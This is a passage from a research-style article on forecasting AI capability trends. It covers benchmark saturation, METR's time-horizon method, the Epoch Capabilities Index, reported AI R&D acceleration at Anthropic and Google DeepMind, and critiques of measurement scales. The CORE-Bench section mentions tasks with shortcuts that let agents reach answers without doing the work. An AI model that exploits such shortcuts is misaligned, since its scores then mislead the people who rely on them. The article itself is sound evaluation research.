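|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 59% |
| 80% | 13% | 77% |
| 100% | 12% | 94% |

Halfway between the measurements, the curves are about 2 points apart, a difference that chance alone can produce on a test with a few hundred projects. A year after the second measurement, the curves are 35 points apart, and two of them never reach 90%.

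The reason is in the formula for a logistic curve:

Score = A / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

A is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, t is time and m is the date at which the score reaches half of A. While the score is far below the ceiling, the exponential term is much larger than 1 and the formula is almost the same as A × e^(k(t − m)). Doubling A then has nearly the same effect as making m earlier by (ln 2)/k, which is 2.7 months at the rate calculated above. Early scores therefore look nearly the same for a test with a 50% ceiling as for one that will reach 100% but gets to its halfway point 2.7 months later. The difference becomes visible only as growth on the first test begins to slow.

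Even nearly complete records leave doubt about the shape of progress. Krakauer fitted straight lines and two kinds of S-curve to the records on five benchmarks, using seven to ten record scores for each. On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the three shapes fitted almost equally well after a penalty for extra constants. The best-fitting curve for HumanEval levelled off at an impossible 104%. An S-curve fitted clearly better than a straight line only on GPQA Diamond, where the record was already above 90% by then.

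FrontierMath Tier 4 provides a rough backtest. The record score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 13% that October. A straight line through those scores reaches 90% in March 2028, while a straight line through their log-odds reaches it in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September 2026, about a month before the log-odds forecast.

That accuracy was partly luck. If GPT-5 Pro had solved five problems instead of six, the log-odds forecast would have moved to around February or March 2027. If it had solved seven, the forecast would have been August 2026. Revising the questions may also have brought the date forward.

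One result already casts doubt on both forecasts of the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 21%, while the straight line gives about 35% for that month and the log-odds line about 30%. Another model may have held the record at the time, but if Astra was the best, the top score roughly doubled in the last two months and neither line fits the path well.

The idea that benchmarks last for a predictable length of time has *failed*, since models have taken from 14 months to about four years to reach 90% on well-known ones. Using a single benchmark's early scores to predict when it will be saturated is *not fairly tested* here, because the examples are few and mostly reconstructed after the event.

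### What saturation shows about real work

A model's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) attributes the decline of classic reasoning benchmarks to their design. They use only text, have answers that are easy to grade, and contain tasks that human experts can do in a few hours. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete, with GPQA as its main example, and suggests dropping at least one of these features by adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting work that needs expert judgement to grade, or posing problems that no human can solve.

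In a small experiment, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The models had saturated text-only science questions but were still unreliable at a household task that requires matching objects with diagrams.

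Much paid work is also harder to test than the tasks in classic benchmarks, because a client may give incomplete instructions or change the requirements, and two experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI proposes evaluating AI through existing systems for judging human work, such as scientific prizes and law reviews. In an early example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

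CORE-Bench shows what researchers can learn from a benchmark after it saturates. It tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published scientific paper's results using the paper's code and data. On the hardest version, the agent must install the necessary software and work out how to run the code by itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task over many steps).

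Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) re-examined the test after an agent had scored close to 100%. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, and shortcuts in 20 that let an agent find the answer without doing the work. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems. The team corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, and the revised test had 39 tasks. The best agent still scored 100% on it, and the next four each scored 97.4%.

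GPT-5 scored 84.6% on the corrected test with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. The same model had scored 26.7% a year earlier, so most of the improvement must have come from the scaffold and the corrections. On the corrected test, switching only the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Codex CLI raised the newer GPT-5.4's score from 51.3% to 94.9%. A forecast based only on improvements in models would have left out two of the reasons CORE-Bench saturated.

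Agents with nearly equal scores also differed in ways that matter to users. Two versions of OpenAI's models both scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run. In repeated trials, five agents averaged a 93% success rate but a reported confidence of only 32%. Their confidence also poorly predicted which answers were right, so users could not rely on it to decide which results to check.

To measure how much an AI agent helps people, Nadgir and colleagues asked five data scientists to reproduce results from 20 papers and randomly assigned who used the agent on which paper. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the 25 with it did.

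The agent needed no help after the initial set-up in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. In the other six, a person had to step in, sometimes with a small suggestion and sometimes to redirect the work completely. A near-perfect benchmark score therefore corresponded to a large time saving on a closely related job. But the five participants had also written the study, and they had no verified answers to check the reproduced results against, so the experiment measured how much faster they finished but not whether their work was more accurate.

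## Has AI progress kept a steady pace?

A benchmark that saturates within two or three years can't show a long-run trend. Two measures cover longer periods. METR's time horizon places easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If progress were steady, the doubling time of time horizons would stay constant and the best ECI score would rise by the same number of points each year.

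### How METR calculates a time horizon

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

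An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 24 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is a fifth of the two-hour horizon.

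The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

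The method becomes unreliable when agents can do nearly every task in the collection. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. If an agent succeeds on 75% of 16-hour tasks and the collection has no longer tasks, the 50% point has to be extrapolated from the curve. The horizon would be 57 hours with β at 0.6 and 107 hours with β at 0.4.

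### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method behind the ECI. It treats each score as the result of a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the set that best reproduces the known scores.

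This makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 130 and 160. An old model scores 27% on the easier benchmark, which implies an ability of 120. A new model scores 50% on the harder one, which implies 160. The comparison works only because other models were run on both benchmarks. A model with an ability of 140, for instance, would score 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, and results like these show how far apart the two difficulties are.

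The formula gives the same scores if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if all abilities and difficulties double and every slope halves. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale has no natural unit, gaining a constant number of points a year is steady progress only on that scale.

### From seven months to less than four

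METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen in each version of its trend.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| Update, November 2026 | Up to November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The figures are not directly comparable, because METR changed the tasks and the period as well as adding models. The period alone matters a good deal. Before METR changed its tasks, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Much of the shortening was therefore already visible, although a single year contains few record-setting models.

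The effect of the new tasks is harder to isolate. In its announcement of version 1.1, METR (2026) says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, none from before 2023, so it could not compare the two versions over the full period. The additional long tasks made recent measurements more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

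The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The fall from 4.3 to 3.6 months could therefore come from better models, the new tasks or both. To separate these effects, METR would have to fit the same models over the same period with each set of tasks.

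Most of the change since the original paper must still come from new models. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of roughly one hour. GPT-6 Astra, released 19 months later, can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only 6.6 hours by then, about a sixth of the actual figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a large systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

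A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given 39 hours, which is almost exactly right. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted in 2025 that the trend since 2024 looked more like 3.5 months, but they had good reason to distrust a trend based on so few models. Extrapolating from the longer record seemed safer but gave a less accurate forecast.

The claim that AI progress is exponential has held up better than the estimate of its growth rate. In its March 2025 paper, METR also tested linear and hyperbolic growth, and an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than either. METR rejected a logistic curve too, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The comparison only covered models released up to March 2025, so it cannot show whether the growth rate has risen since.

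### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April 2026. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with data from March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from version 1.1
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

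The two indices Epoch AI built for the test use a formula like the ECI's, but apply it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a steady pace on all four measures.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
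|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes. |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at a different pace. |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | The pace changes at most once, on a date chosen from the data. |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly. |
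| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year. |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises in a way that depends on p, which is above 1. |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The part that grows does so by a fixed percentage every year. |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite on a fixed date. |

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely known example.

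Epoch AI used expanding-window validation to judge how well the curves predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later results and recorded the errors, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose beforehand to rank the curves by their typical error over the next six months, and also checked errors for the next result alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

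It repeated the exercise with four versions of the data. One contained every model that set a record on release, and another contained only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values. One of these held the record flat between releases, and the other drew a line from each record to the next, which prevents a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

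Progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics was faster than a single trend line from 2023 would suggest. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

Soon after a trend breaks, a one-time jump and a faster pace are easy to confuse. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, then jumps by 5 points and starts rising by 25 a year. Three months after the jump, it is about 11 points higher than just before it. An analyst who assumed a steady climb over that period would calculate a pace of about 45 points a year, almost double the new rate.

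Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration. It tested each ranking of the curves by leaving out one observation, or one tenth of the daily data, at a time and checking whether a different curve came out ahead. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. These curves diverge later because some imply a new steady pace, while others imply a pace that keeps rising.

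The cause is also uncertain. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time within a few months of the first reasoning models, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models describes the break well, but it would not have warned a forecaster in advance, because there were almost no reasoning models to fit before September 2024.

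WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The backtest in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* slightly underestimated progress after September 2024, the month of o1's release, as we would expect if the trend broke upward then. The error was small, which suggests that extending the old trend line can still give a usable forecast for a year, even across such a break, although the error would grow over time if the faster pace continued.

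### Reports from inside the companies

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress sped up further at one company and kept a steady pace at another. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

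That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

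Unreleased models also affect the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend.

Some of the increase may date from the arrival of reasoning models. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled in February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then stayed constant. The period before October 2025 would contain about twelve months at the old pace and seven at the new one, for an average of 1.37 times the old pace. Progress after October would then look almost 1.5 times as fast as before, even though the pace had not changed that month. The estimate of 1.9 is well above that, but the bottom of its confidence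 interval, 1.5, is barely above it.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check either judgement properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

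According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

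Both statements could be true. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so a company needs ever more research effort to keep its pace. AI assistance could supply that extra effort without making progress any faster. The two companies' results are also compatible, because the companies use different indices and have different models, and one may have sped up more. Neither has published enough data for outsiders to put both on the same scale.

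Counting discoveries is a way to check AI progress without relying on benchmark scores. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms in August 2026 to see whether language models had changed the rate of discovery. Such series count results that people wanted, but they can also rise because more people are searching. If an AI tool makes each search ten times cheaper, the number of software flaws found may rise sharply even if the tool is no more capable than last year's. To measure ability, researchers would also need to know how much effort went into each discovery.

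### What happens if compute growth slows

METR's trend has so far coincided with rapid growth in training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so the trend would slow if compute did. A simplified version of their reasoning starts with

H = k × (A × C)^γ

where H is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and k and γ are constants. If A doubles, developers get the same result from half the compute. The growth rate of H is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C.

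Better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments, and they become harder to find as the easy improvements run out. Suppose A grows at a rate proportional to C^λ / A^φ, where λ is the benefit of more experiments and φ is the increase in difficulty. That rate stays constant only if C^λ and A^φ grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/φ times as fast as C. The growth of H is then

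growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of C

The factors multiplying the growth of C are all constant, so halving compute growth eventually halves the growth of time horizons, even if researchers keep improving their algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 4.4-fold a year, which is 2.14 doublings. If time horizons double every seven months, they double 1.71 times a year, or 0.8 times for each doubling of compute. If compute only doubled each year, time horizons would eventually take 15 months to double. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, so it would then take two and a half years instead of 14 months. The slowdown would not be immediate, because algorithms would keep improving at close to their old rate for a while.

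Whitfill and colleagues applied their full model to OpenAI's projection of its own compute. In one case, they projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than simple extrapolation suggested.

That projection depends on two assumptions that recent evidence has weakened. One is that both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons double 2.8 times a year. If compute still grows 4.4-fold a year, that is 1.3 doublings of time horizon for each doubling of compute. Either the ratio between the two changed, or the compute that matters for time horizons grew faster than total training compute. The second is plausible for reinforcement learning compute, which developers expanded from a small base.

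The model also rules out progress that sustains itself through software alone. In the model, AI systems do not speed up the researchers who build them, whereas METR believes such a speedup is the main reason for Anthropic's current acceleration. If METR is right, a slowdown in compute would matter less than Whitfill and colleagues projected.

Compute would still matter, as a calculation by Cotra shows. If compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, doubling the overall pace without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. In a simple model where research labour and experimental compute are equally important, output rises with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would require nine times as much labour. AI can provide some of that labour, but each further gain requires a larger increase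 in labour if laboratories cannot run more experiments.

### Where the exponential has held

All three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's test concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. In March 2026, METR researchers found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

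The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But a handful of tasks with ratings like these isn't enough to estimate a doubling time.

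*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on work that their employees gave to AI. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long.

A lower time horizon can still grow exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew at the same rate as those on METR's tasks, they would be 18 months behind. Between June and October 2026, however, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which is stronger evidence against the exponential. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have given the AI harder tasks as it improved, or some that nobody could have completed.

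For software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, the rule of steady exponential growth has *held with changed parameters*. Growth is still roughly exponential, but the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. The stricter claim that the rate stays constant has *failed*, since the time horizon METR found 19 months later was about six times as long as the original trend predicted. We need more data to tell whether the new rate is steady or still rising. For work that depends on judgement, the rule is *not fairly tested*.

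## How much of a trend depends on the measuring scale?

Anyone who claims that AI progress has accelerated is comparing the size of recent gains with that of earlier ones. This comparison makes sense only if one unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

### Rankings and equal steps

Some scales only put things in order. Finishing positions in a race show who was faster, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Other scales have equal steps. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 20°C and 30°C, and the two differences are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86.

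Progress is "smooth" if successive gains are similar in size, includes a "jump" if one gain is much larger than the others, and is "accelerating" if the gains per year keep growing. All three descriptions depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which a ranking doesn't provide. Percentage growth also requires a true zero. Just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, a model with an ECI score of 150 isn't 25% more capable than one with a score of 120.

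The table shows five imaginary models, released a year apart, on three scales.

| Model | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on a benchmark with a steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 1 minute | 0.03% |
| B | 120 | 4 minutes | 2% |
| C | 130 | 16 minutes | 50% |
| D | 140 | 64 minutes | 98% |
| E | 150 | 256 minutes | 99.97% |

Progress looks linear on the index, exponential on the time horizon and step-like on the benchmark. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and a formula can convert any column into another. For an analyst who knows only the ranking, all three descriptions of the trend are equally justified.

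### Lewis's case against the current scales

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI capability has equal steps. A score imperfectly reflects the skill a test measures, which is itself an imperfect guide to what people care about. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but few people would call them 50% better.

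The ECI's units depend on the curve that Epoch AI uses to convert scores into ability. With a logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is twice as large a gain in ability as a rise from 27% to 50%. With a straight line, it is about 1.65 times as large. We can't tell from the data which is right, because a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explains about 87% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explains about 86%.

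Lewis thinks the choice of curve mostly affects the details, and is more concerned that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models they have now and expect soon. If new tests are more sensitive to small differences, steady progress can look faster. The ECI's formula corrects for this, but only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

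This could explain why both the ECI and time horizons appeared to speed up in 2024. Reasoning models arrived around the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the skills those models were best at. Lewis found that, on average, scores on benchmarks from 2024 onwards rose about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as scores on earlier ones.

METR's task collection has a similar divide. About a quarter of its tasks are single, very short software actions, while most of the others take many steps. A small gain in reliability per step can make a large difference to the chance of completing a long task, so steady improvement could look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks. METR's scores do begin to rise faster at about that point.

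Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same data. The divide also doesn't easily explain the further speed-up that ryan_greenblatt found in 2025, when leading models were already well past the shortest tasks.

Time horizons have a true zero and familiar units, but equal steps in minutes may not be equal steps in capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then appear as repeated doublings of the time horizon. Each doubling corresponds to a model completing about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks.

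### Forecasting without equal steps

A forecaster often doesn't need a scale with equal steps. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best time horizon will pass 24 hours by December. An order-preserving change of scale converts the threshold along with the models' scores, so it can't make a correct forecast wrong.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of this kind. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be a little under 20 hours, and Cotra's median guess was 24. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. We can learn from that result without assuming that every doubling is an equal gain in capability.

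The scale still affects the extrapolation, because a straight line through the horizons gives a different forecast from a straight line through their logarithms. Forecasters can choose whichever has predicted later results better, but the data may fit both equally well. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four statistical models to METR's data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

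Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating a trend in one measure as the growth rate of AI capability, but a much weaker objection to using the trend to predict the next result on the same measure.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. It replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces.

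The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard, a tiny improvement could raise a horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is nearly four doublings, or 27 months of progress at METR's original rate.

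Nguyen and Fithian checked the spline on new data by dividing the tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their spline models beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from systems, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves were nearly identical, so the flat stretch has little effect on recent horizons.

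Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score that they did not convert into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general success on its tasks than of the length of task a system can do.

Ability scores of this kind have equal steps in a narrow sense, because each step multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Lewis accepts that such a scale is possible but points out that its units describe success on test questions, not the broader ability those questions are meant to measure. The steps are equal only if success rises equally sharply with ability on every task, and Lewis doubts that it does for METR's tasks.

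### Errors in human times

METR's calculation treats every human completion time as exact, even when it is only an estimate. ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend in November 2026 to include this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

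Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because they depend on ratios. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The date at which models reach a given horizon shifts by only about 1.2 doublings. That is about eight months with the original doubling time of seven months, and just over four months with METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months.

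An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks seem shorter than they are. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), one of the lead researchers argues that such errors have little effect on the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

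For example, suppose METR estimates short tasks correctly, but the tasks it puts at 16 hours really take 32. A measured rise in the horizon from one minute to 16 hours would then be 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so METR would overstate the doubling time by about 10%. For a measured rise from one hour to 16, the same error would mean five doublings instead of four, an overstatement of 25%. Recent changes of pace are therefore less certain than the long-run trend. In the same note, METR warns that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

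### METR's own modelling choices

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much time horizon estimates depend on the method of analysis. It focuses on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and therefore the most sensitive estimate. The standard method gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis or data | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
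|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to about 35% |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Correct for random errors in human times | Falls to about 7.6 hours, with great uncertainty |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |

The last result is surprising because a better record produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

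METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these changes, often a factor of two in each direction. It also affects the pace of the trend. METR's 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and about seven months on METR's own tasks.

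Most of the changes in the table shorten the newest horizons more than the older ones, so they also weaken the evidence for acceleration. The best horizon rose from about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. After METR left out the public tasks and corrected for errors in human times, its lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes. If Sonnet's horizon stayed at an hour, the doubling time would be about five months. A trend based on two models is crude, but this doubling time is still shorter than the original seven months.

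Model rankings depend less on the choice of formula. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's formula with one in which a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a problem takes humans. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the two formulas ranked models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

Redefining the horizon can change the pace much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. Under this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

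*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* points out that the new definition can give a horizon of over 800,000 years. The horizon is the point where the human and AI success curves cross, so if the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one can move it enormously. The measure's inventor replied that METR needs better human data, but that using a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

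### When a new version replaces an old one

METR's version 1.1 expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged.

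The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. This would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 5.8 months with no change in the models. Even a slope at the top of the interval would only shorten it to five months, so the new tasks alone probably don't explain METR's later estimate of 4.3 months.

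Seven systems are too few to measure the stretching precisely. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. A sample this small would detect a true slope of 1.206 only about 63% of the time, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact.

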